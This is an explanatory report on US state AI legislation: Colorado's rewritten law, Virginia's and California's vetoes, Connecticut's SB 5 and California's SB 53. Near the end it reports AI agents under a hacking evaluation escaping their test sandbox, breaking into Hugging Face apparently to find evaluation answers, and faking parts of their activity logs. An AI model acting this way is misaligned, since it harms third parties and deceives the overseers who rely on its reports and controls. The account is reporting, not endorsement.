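| Risk policies and yearly reviews for bias | Required of deployers | Omitted |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
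| After an unfavorable decision | Correction of data and an appeal | A plain-language explanation, correction of factual data and human review |
| Small organizations | Exempt from some duties | No exemption by size |
| Use of AI to increase diversity | Exempt from the definition of discrimination | Exemption omitted |

The replacement only partly met Polis's objections. Companies no longer have to run a program to look for discrimination, but they still have to explain decisions and let people contest them. The law has no exemption for small organizations, which is surprising because Polis had worried about small deployers in particular. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed to a new provision that voids any contract clause shifting the cost of a party's own discrimination to someone else. The law also makes allowances for insurers, lenders and healthcare organizations that other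 rules already cover.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a consumer advocacy group, objected that the rewrite removed many important safety and testing requirements (EPIC, 2026). These requirements matter because testing many decisions regularly could reveal whether a system rejects one group more often than another. An applicant who receives an explanation of their own rejection may be able to correct a wrong income figure, but can't detect that pattern.

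In October 2026, Weiser's department published draft rules that kept the January 1 start date. The department promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce replied that such a promise would not bind later enforcement decisions and asked for at least 12 months after the final rules. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

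As of December 2026, the 2024 law has been repealed and its successor takes effect in weeks. The lawsuit remains open, and the docket showed no injunction request from xAI by mid-November. Unless the judge changes the order, companies will have duties from January 1 that the attorney general cannot yet enforce. As late as July, the Trump administration named the repealed law in a proposal aimed at state AI laws, as reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

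### Virginia's veto

Like Colorado's law, Virginia's HB 2094 placed duties on both developers and deployers of high-risk AI, but the duties were lighter. It would have applied only when an AI system's output was the principal basis for a decision, and the maximum fine was $10,000, for a willful violation. Lawyers generally saw it as friendlier to business than Colorado's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The bill narrowly passed both chambers in February 2025.

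Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on March 24. He wrote that its "rigid framework" failed to account for how quickly the industry was changing, and that the bill would most burden small firms and startups without large legal departments, according to the National Law Review's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025). He also argued that existing Virginia laws on discrimination, privacy and data use already protected consumers. He put the cost to AI developers at nearly $30 million, according to the same article.

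Polis had raised much the same objections about cost and small companies before signing a stricter law. He had not made Youngkin's argument about existing law, which is only partly convincing. An applicant can sue an employer for discrimination without any AI statute, but first has to suspect that software played a part. HB 2094 would have required companies to guard against discrimination before anyone complained.

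On the day he vetoed HB 2094, Youngkin signed another AI bill, HB 2124, which extended Virginia's libel and slander laws to AI-generated content. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that had supported that bill, regretted in *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another* (2025) that HB 2094 would "have to wait another year". The votes on HB 2094 had been so close that its supporters had no realistic chance of overriding the veto. Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, succeeded Youngkin in January 2026, but no new version of HB 2094 appears to have become law by that December.

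### Connecticut: two threats and a joint bill

James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, had worked with Rodriguez on matching bills for 2024, hoping that other states or Congress would copy them. Maroney's bill, SB 2, passed the state Senate, but as Colorado's bill neared its final votes, Lamont announced that he would veto SB 2. "I'm just not convinced that you want 50 states each doing their own thing," he said, in remarks that Rinehart quoted. He also did not want Connecticut to go first.

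House Speaker Matt Ritter then declined to call a vote on the bill. In 2025, the Senate passed another version, Lamont again threatened a veto and Ritter again kept the bill off the floor, according to Hartford Business Journal's *What are the new AI laws in Connecticut?*. All three men were Democrats. By not holding a vote, Ritter spared House members from going on record for a bill that would fail anyway, and spared Lamont from vetoing a bill from his own party.

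In 2026, Maroney, Lamont and Attorney General William Tong wrote SB 5 together, according to *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026), from the Connecticut governor's office. The bill passed the House 131 to 17 and the Senate 32 to 4, Broadband Breakfast reported in *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026). Lamont announced on June 2 that he had signed it.

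The new law covers much more than automated decisions. Its 39 sections include rules for companion chatbots and protections for whistleblowers at companies developing frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. But its rules for hiring and other employment decisions are mild. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, write that they require disclosure but not risk assessments, and do not mention algorithmic discrimination. The rules apply only to systems that employers deploy on or after October 1, 2027.

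### Did Polis's letter cause the delays?

Most of the opposition in Colorado predated Polis's letter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked him for a veto on May 7, the day before the bill's final passage. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry group, did the same on May 10. The Colorado Technology Association wrote to him the day before he signed, calling the process rushed. The bill itself also set a late start date, which gave opponents nearly two years to seek changes whether or not Polis encouraged them.

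Polis's stated concerns about the Colorado law made it easier for companies to argue for a delay. A week after he signed it, the American Financial Services Association, which represents lenders, and other business groups wrote to thank him for the concerns in his signing statement, but said most of their own remained unaddressed (AFSA, 2024). An official at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote that the statement "sounded more like a veto and a cautionary tale for other states". TechFreedom's *Please Pause and Improve Colorado's AI Law (SB 24-205)* (2025), an August 2025 letter to state policymakers, cited interest in revisiting the law from both Polis and Weiser, the attorney general who was supposed to enforce it, as a reason to pause it.

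But Polis could not get what he wanted by asking. Legislators let the first amending bill die, rejected his request for a delay the same week, and delayed the law by only five months at the special session. Polis had called that session himself, which he could have done without writing any letter. His June 2024 agreement with Rodriguez is the best evidence that the objections themselves had an effect, because it committed the sponsor to revising the law. Even then, the two men needed almost two more years to produce a bill that could pass.

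Connecticut offers a rough comparison. Lamont never signed a law with objections, yet within weeks of Colorado replacing its law, his state had a similar one, focused on telling people about automated decisions and with no duty to test for bias. Both governors had doubts about state regulation and faced similar industry lobbying. Colorado would probably have weakened its law even if Polis had signed it without comment, though perhaps later.

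The approaching start dates probably contributed more to the changes than the letter did. Five months before the law was due to take effect, the legislature delayed it. The legislature then replaced the law less than seven weeks before the new date, after xAI and the federal government had sued.

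## California's veto of the frontier AI bill SB 1047, 2024

SB 1047 would have required the developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Unlike the Colorado and Virginia bills, which dealt with particular uses of AI, SB 1047 regulated how companies built and released models, regardless of use. This was Newsom's main objection to the bill.

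### What the final bill required

The text sent to Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations if that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further, became the developer of a new covered model if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. No model on the market in 2024 was known to be large enough to be covered.

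A training run at the bill's computing threshold of 10^26 operations could fall above or below its $100 million cost threshold, depending on the price of chip time. A leading AI chip of 2024 could do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, so the run would take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, it would cost about $140 million. At $1 an hour, it would cost about $70 million and fall outside the bill. A state agency was to update the computing threshold every year from 2027, but it could not lower the cost threshold.

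The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

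Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety and security protocol, and publish a redacted copy. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for dangerous abilities and when it would shut the model down. The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which critics called a kill switch. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) noted that the shutdown requirement applied to models that companies directly control, so a company that had published its model for anyone to download did not have to be able to switch off other people's copies.

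The bill would have required developers to assess whether a covered model could cause critical harm before releasing it, and to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. They could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. From 2026, they would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and have a senior officer sign an annual statement of compliance. They would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about any safety incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of a model or a model acting without a user's request. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who could be training a covered model and be able to shut down their work.

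Under the bill, only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking the safety rules. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Fines would have applied only if a violation had caused injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek damages or a court order. The bill would also have protected employees who told the state about dangers.

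Newsom described the Board of Frontier Models as a state entity that would "oversee the development of these models". That exaggerates its role in the final bill. The board's nine members would have approved the state's safety guidance and its regulations on thresholds and audits, but they could not have licensed a model or stopped its release. His description closely matches the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which summarized the March version five months before the bill passed.

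### The August amendments

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told legislators in July that it would support the bill if they amended it. The company wanted the state to hold developers responsible for catastrophes they failed to prevent, but to have less power to dictate safety practices in advance. It also opposed creating a new regulator. Wiener accepted many, but not all, of its proposals. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists the amended text under August 19 and a further version under August 22.

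| Subject | Before August | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| State body | A new Frontier Model Division, under a board | A board only, to approve regulations and guidance |
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to prevent such a risk |
| Fines | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | No criminal penalty in the bill |
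| Fine-tuned models | Covered above a computing threshold | Covered only if the work also cost more than $10 million |

The change to "reasonable care" mattered because courts already use that standard in negligence cases, while "reasonable assurance" sounded closer to a guarantee. The final bill also required judges to consider the quality of a developer's safety protocol and how it compared with those of similar companies. A good protocol would therefore strengthen a company's position after an accident, much as Anthropic had wanted. But the attorney general could still ask a court to order a developer to comply before anyone was hurt.

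On August 21, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain of it. Anthropic did not formally ask Newsom to sign. OpenAI wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill.

### How the legislature voted

The Senate first passed SB 1047 on May 21 by 32 to 1, with seven senators not voting, according to LegiScan. The Assembly vote on August 28 was closer, at 48 to 16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). The roll call count was 41 to 9, and seven members on each side added their votes afterward, which may explain why press reports differ. Seven Democrats voted against the bill and two Republicans for it.

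The Senate approved the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9, according to the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of the Wikipedia article. That was three more votes than the Senate needed to override a veto, but the bill's 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of the 54 needed there.

### Who wanted a signature and who wanted a veto

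Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that would codify commitments large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Elon Musk said California should probably pass the bill, although it would have covered the large models his company xAI planned to build.

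Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. So did Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, who argued that it would hurt academic research and open models, which developers publish for others to download and modify. Developers of open models worried that they would be held responsible for other people's changes. The bill did hold them responsible for some modified copies, but its literal wording excluded copies that someone else had fine-tuned for $10 million or less, which may have been a drafting mistake.

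Eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom on August 15, before the Assembly voted, to say they would support a veto. They acknowledged that it was unusual for them to comment on a state bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, led the group, and Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, also signed. They argued that the bill concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes at the expense of harms already happening, that scientists had not yet developed reliable tests for the dangers it covered, and that it would discourage companies from publishing open models. They also thought Congress was better placed to handle national security threats. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, published her own statement against the bill the next day.

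These letters made a veto politically easier, since Newsom could now reject a bill from his own party with some of its best-known members on his side. Their argument that scientists lacked good tests was serious, because a developer cannot show that it took reasonable care without some agreement on what careful testing involves. But the bill required developers to consider industry practice and federal guidance, and gave the state until January 2027 to issue its first binding rules for audits.

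### Was size the wrong trigger?

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) criticized the bill for basing regulation on a model's cost and computing power rather than its "actual risks".

The bill's drafters had practical reasons to base its threshold on computing power. A company can estimate how much it will use before training begins, when the bill's first duties applied, but cannot yet test the model. Larger training runs had also generally produced more capable models, including in areas their developers had not specifically aimed for. President Biden's 2023 executive order had used the same figure of 10^26 operations for its reporting rule. A threshold of $100 million exempted universities and nearly all startups.

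The bill used a model's size only to decide which developers had to investigate its risks, and then made release depend on those risks, as Newsom wanted. A developer could have released a huge model if tests showed that it could not help with weapons or cyberattacks, although the company would still have had to pay for the testing, paperwork and audits. Any system based purely on risk would have to decide who must run the tests.

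Newsom was right that computing power is an imperfect guide to a model's dangers. Two weeks before the veto, OpenAI had released o1-preview, which gained much of its ability from doing more computation while answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on many tests. DeepSeek said the final training run for R1's base model cost about $5.6 million. The state could have lowered the bill's computing threshold, but R1 would still have been far below the bill's minimum training cost. The most capable models continued to come from companies that spent much more, so the threshold would have covered the models most likely to pose new dangers first, but not cheaper models that later caught up.

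### Smaller models and a false sense of security

Newsom argued that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered. This is plausible in biology, where researchers can train a model to design proteins with far less computing power than a general chatbot needs. That is a reason to write another rule for biological models, but it doesn't show that the largest models should go unregulated in the meantime.

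The argument is also hard to reconcile with Newsom's concern, in the same sentence, about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". A bill that covered small models would have burdened many more companies and university laboratories. If Newsom had taken his own objection literally, he would have asked Wiener for more regulation, which most of the bill's industry opponents did not want.

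Newsom also warned that regulating only the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security". People might assume that the state had dealt with AI risks and ignore those that remained. He offered no evidence for this, and the same objection could apply to any safety law that covers only part of a problem. The bill also partly guarded against complacency by requiring each developer to assess, in its annual statement to the attorney general, the risk that following its own protocol would not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. The state would have seen this assessment, though the public might not have.

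### Could a rule about use prevent a catastrophe?

Newsom also objected that the bill's scope did not depend on whether a company used AI in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. This was somewhat misleading, because a developer needed a safety protocol for the model, not for each function.

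Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor who opposed the bill, made a fuller case for regulating how AI is used. He compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. On this view, the law should regulate the finished product, because the motor's maker cannot know where it will end up. The comparison works well for ordinary harms. For example, an employer knows which applicants its software rejected, but the company that trained the underlying model usually does not.

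Regulating how AI is used works less well for the catastrophes in SB 1047. Someone planning a biological attack is already breaking the law and will not register as a high-risk user. A thief steals a model before any regulated use begins, and a model could also cause harm during the developer's own tests, before it has any customers. Unlike the maker of a motor, the developer can check whether its product gives useful help with weapons and train it to refuse.

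The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued similarly in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that if developers may build dangerous systems, the state can only tell people what not to do with them and has "no way to enforce that on users". This argument is most convincing for models that anyone can download, since a developer cannot withdraw them. A company that runs a model on its own computers can still watch for misuse and close accounts.

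Some rules about use would help prevent catastrophes. The state could restrict how electricity companies let AI control their equipment, or require firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. SB 1047 did not include these rules, which would work for models of any size. They would complement duties on developers, but a state that relied on them alone would have to find every place where a dangerous model could do harm.

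### The demand for evidence

Newsom wrote that California should not settle for a law without an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He seems to have meant a study of how quickly models were improving and what dangers were likely to follow. He pointed to guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing and to studies of the state's infrastructure under his 2023 executive order. He had given a similar reason for vetoing the cryptocurrency bill in 2022, while his administration was studying the subject.

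Legislators have good reason to want evidence before they write technical rules into law, especially rules that may be hard to loosen later. But an AI catastrophe might give little warning, and Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for one. The bill would also have produced some of the evidence he wanted. Developers would have kept detailed test results, auditors would have examined their safety practices, and the attorney general would have received incident reports. Without the bill, the state had to rely on what companies chose to publish.

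Newsom's reliance on federal work turned out badly. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, and that June his administration renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute and changed its priorities.

Newsom rejected one of the main arguments made by OpenAI and the members of Congress who opposed the bill, which was that the federal government should deal with these risks. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also said that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. Wiener could reasonably read this as an invitation to try again, and his next frontier AI bill, SB 53, became law in 2025.

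### What Newsom announced with the veto

Crouse (2024) reported in *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* that the governor's office said the bill fell short of "a flexible, comprehensive solution to curbing the potential catastrophic risks". The office also announced several measures, none of which placed any duty on developers. Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court, to help develop guardrails for AI. He also told state agencies to expand their work on threats to infrastructure, and promised to work with the legislature on the subject in 2025.

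Choosing Li was awkward because she had campaigned against the bill and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her startup. Including Chayes and Cuéllar made the group harder to dismiss as a concession to the bill's opponents. The group's later report supported several ideas from SB 1047, including whistleblower protections.

Newsom also presented the veto as an exception to his active record on AI. The legislature had sent him 38 AI bills that session, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2024). He wrote that he had signed more than a dozen in the previous 30 days. Those laws covered subjects such as deepfakes and election misinformation, and none required companies to test frontier models for catastrophic risks.

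### Why did he veto it?

Many of the bill's supporters believed that Newsom had given in to the technology industry. Companies and investors had lobbied hard for a veto, and The Hill described weeks of doubt over what he would do, which suggests that both sides still had something to gain by pressing him. But this doesn't prove that the lobbying caused the veto, and Newsom had also angered parts of the industry by signing other AI bills that month.

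Newsom may also have vetoed the bill because he worried about the state's economy. At an AI event in May, he had warned that California could put itself in a perilous position if it regulated too much. Technology companies and their employees pay a large share of the state's taxes, and he noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, cited the same figure in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). They argued that because so many of the companies were in the state, the veto was "a setback for responsible AI development around the world".

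Some observers thought Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he was preparing to run for president and wanted to keep the goodwill of wealthy donors and party leaders. Nancy Pelosi's opposition to the bill gave him a reason to be careful, but the evidence for this explanation is mostly that a veto would have served his interests.

On September 17, at a conference held by Salesforce, Newsom said he was worried about the bill's "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers. His veto message does not mention open-source models. In it, he objects that the bill ignored small models, which was not what Meta or Andreessen Horowitz had complained about. Concern for the industry therefore probably mattered more than the message suggests, whether or not it came from lobbying. He may also have sincerely believed that the bill was badly designed, since he had vetoed the autonomous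 truck bill two days before this one with a similar appeal to expertise and flexible rules.

### Why no override followed

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists "Consideration of Governor's veto pending" as the last action, on the day of the veto. Neither chamber voted on an override. Legislators had finished their regular work on August 31, and many were campaigning for the November election. California's constitution allows them to pass a vetoed bill after August 31, but the bill expired when the two-year session ended on November 30.

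To override the veto, supporters would also have needed six more votes in the Assembly. More than a dozen members had not voted in August, so this was mathematically possible. But those members would have faced a harder vote than the one they had avoided, because most of them would have been opposing a governor from their own party who had Pelosi and eight other members of Congress on his side. The legislature had not overridden any governor since 1980. Wiener had just won Newsom's public agreement that California should have some law on catastrophic AI risks, and he had more to gain by writing a bill the governor might sign than by seeking an override.

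## California's SB 53: a frontier AI law written after a veto, 2024 to 2025

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Senator Wiener wrote both bills. The new law requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety practices, follow them, and report certain serious incidents to the state. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require outside audits or a way to shut a model down, or bar companies from releasing dangerous models.

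### What Newsom's experts recommended

The three experts Newsom named when he vetoed SB 1047, Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and issued its final report on June 17, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The report was more general than the analysis of AI capabilities Newsom had called for in his veto message. It drew principles for legislators from case studies and did not endorse a particular bill.

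The group called its approach "trust but verify". It reasoned that companies understand their own models best, so the state should let them choose their safety methods but require them to disclose enough for others to check the results.

Supporters of SB 53 listed the main recommendations in a letter reproduced in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The group wanted developers to disclose their models' risks, what they were doing about those risks, and the results of pre-release tests, including tests by outsiders. It favored requiring companies to report serious incidents and allowing users to report them. It suggested protecting whistleblowers who report dangerous conduct even if the conduct breaks no law. It also advised the state to prepare to replace the measure it uses to decide which models to regulate, not just adjust the threshold.

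The group found "unclear but growing evidence" for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 had called such risks hypothetical a year earlier.

### How Wiener rebuilt his bill

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 with two of the less disputed parts of SB 1047, the whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate passed that small bill 37 to 0 on May 28. On July 9, three weeks after the experts' final report, he announced amendments that would make the bill a transparency law for the largest AI companies, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

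The table compares the final text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) with that of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025).

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training, at a cost above $100 million | More than 10^26 operations, including later training; no minimum cost | Compute threshold kept |
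| Companies with full duties | Every developer of a covered model | Only those with annual revenue above $500 million | Revenue test added |
| Safety framework | Written before training; redacted copy published | Published; company must follow it and review it yearly | Kept |
| Release of dangerous models | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No restriction; company publishes a summary of its risk assessments | Dropped |
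| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None; company discloses how far outside evaluators were involved | Dropped |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No requirement | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if life is in imminent danger | Kept, with a narrower definition |
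| Models used inside the company | Covered by the rule against unreasonable risk | Regular summaries of catastrophic risk assessments go to the state | Reporting added |
| Whistleblowers | Employees generally | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Kept, but narrowed |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; attorney general can seek damages | No general duty of care; attorney general can seek civil penalties | Dropped |
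| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | Reduced |
| CalCompute | Plan due by January 2026, if funded | Plan due by January 2027, if funded | Kept |

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

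A large developer's framework must explain how the company decides that a model could pose such a risk and what it does next. It must also cover how the company protects unreleased models from theft, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it addresses the risk that a model used internally will get around its oversight. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has lighter duties. It must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

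The law makes voluntary safety promises enforceable by the attorney general, since a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. But the law is seriously limited because the developer writes the framework and can weaken it later, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 does not forbid developers from weakening or abandoning promises to pause development near certain danger points. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had done so, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

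SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to owe it. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation would have been at least $10 million, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. But SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because the state can seek a fine for a missing document or a broken promise before there is any harm or imminent threat.

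Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for ignoring smaller models, but SB 53 has the same compute threshold and applies its main duties to fewer companies. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed". The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. SB 1047 would have left the compute threshold to a state agency.

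SB 53 improves the threshold by counting the computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which developers increasingly use to make models more capable after initial training. It also has no cost test, so cheaper computing does not exempt a model from the law.

### The September amendments and the lobbying

Wiener made further concessions shortly before the final votes. The July version would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September. Amendments dated September 5 redirected incident reports from the separately elected attorney general to the Office of Emergency Services, which is part of the governor's administration. Legislators also removed a provision that would have let the attorney general update which developers the law covered.

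Late amendments also narrowed who could use the whistleblower protections, the San Francisco Public Press reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final law protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". California's general whistleblower law still protects an engineer outside that group who reports a violation of SB 53. But SB 53 offers that engineer no protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, which was the case the experts had worried about.

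Anthropic endorsed the bill in September. The Hill reported that Jack Clark, its head of policy, praised the bill for setting transparency requirements "without imposing prescriptive technical mandates". This approach was close to what Anthropic had asked for in 2024. OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they followed comparable federal or European ones.

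By September 9, eight business groups had publicly opposed the bill, including TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Chamber of Progress, which had also opposed Colorado's law, argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and the paperwork too heavy for startups. It also objected to a $100 million cost threshold. The final bill had no such threshold and exempted companies with revenue of $500 million or less from the framework, which greatly weakened the objections about the threshold and startups. The group's concern that safety reports could reveal weaknesses to attackers was more substantial. The law lets companies redact such details but requires them to describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why.

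The Assembly passed the bill on September 12, and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists 59 votes in favor, 11 more than SB 1047 had received. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), compared with 30 to 9 in its final vote on SB 1047. A year of study and compromise had won over some Assembly members but hardly changed the Senate's position.

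### What Newsom wrote when he signed

*Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) credits the experts' report with providing a roadmap and offers the law as a blueprint for others while the country lacks national AI safety standards. The message contains no list of objections like the one Governor Polis attached to Colorado's law, which is unsurprising because Wiener told KQED that he had worked with Newsom on a bill "that he would sign".

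Newsom devoted much of his signing message to what California should do if the federal government adopted its own standards. If those standards "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill", he wrote, California should align its law with them so that companies would not face duplicate or conflicting rules. He asked legislators to watch for such standards while keeping "the high bar established by SB 53". He did not offer to defer to weaker federal rules, although Congress could preempt the law without his consent.

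SB 53 already contains a limited version of this arrangement for incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A company can then declare that it will follow the federal requirements instead, even if they involve no report to California. If it fails to meet them, it violates the state law. OpenAI had wanted a broader exemption covering safety practices as well as incidents.

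### The first year in force

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The first well-known test of its incident reporting rule came that summer, when OpenAI was evaluating how well some of its models could hack. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks. According to KQED, the models found an unknown flaw in the service that supplied software to their isolated test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, apparently to look for the answers to the evaluation.

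The state did not require a report. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack caused none of these.

It was less clear whether the incident fit the fourth kind, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, and investigators from the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had faked parts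 of their activity logs. A regulator could have argued that the exclusion did not apply, but would still have had to show the increase in catastrophic risk.

Compliance with the rest of the law is difficult to judge. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but not whether its staff follow it. Incident reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from public records requests, and the state's first anonymized report on incidents is not due until January 2027.

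Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in mid-November. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment despite knowing they were dangerous, missed signs that they had escaped, and misled the public about its oversight. He also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). Bonta does not appear to have won a penalty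 under SB 53 by early December 2026.

### Did the veto lead to a better law?

The case for the veto rests partly on the experts' report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that SB 53 suits a technology whose risks are still uncertain, because it produces evidence for later laws without fixing today's safety methods in statute. It also notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. One of its 13 authors, Cuéllar, co-led Newsom's working group and has since joined Anthropic, so the paper is not entirely impartial. But its argument has merit, because SB 53 is shorter and clearer than SB 1047, avoids that bill's confusing rules on fine-tuned models, and gives the state regular information about models that companies have not released.

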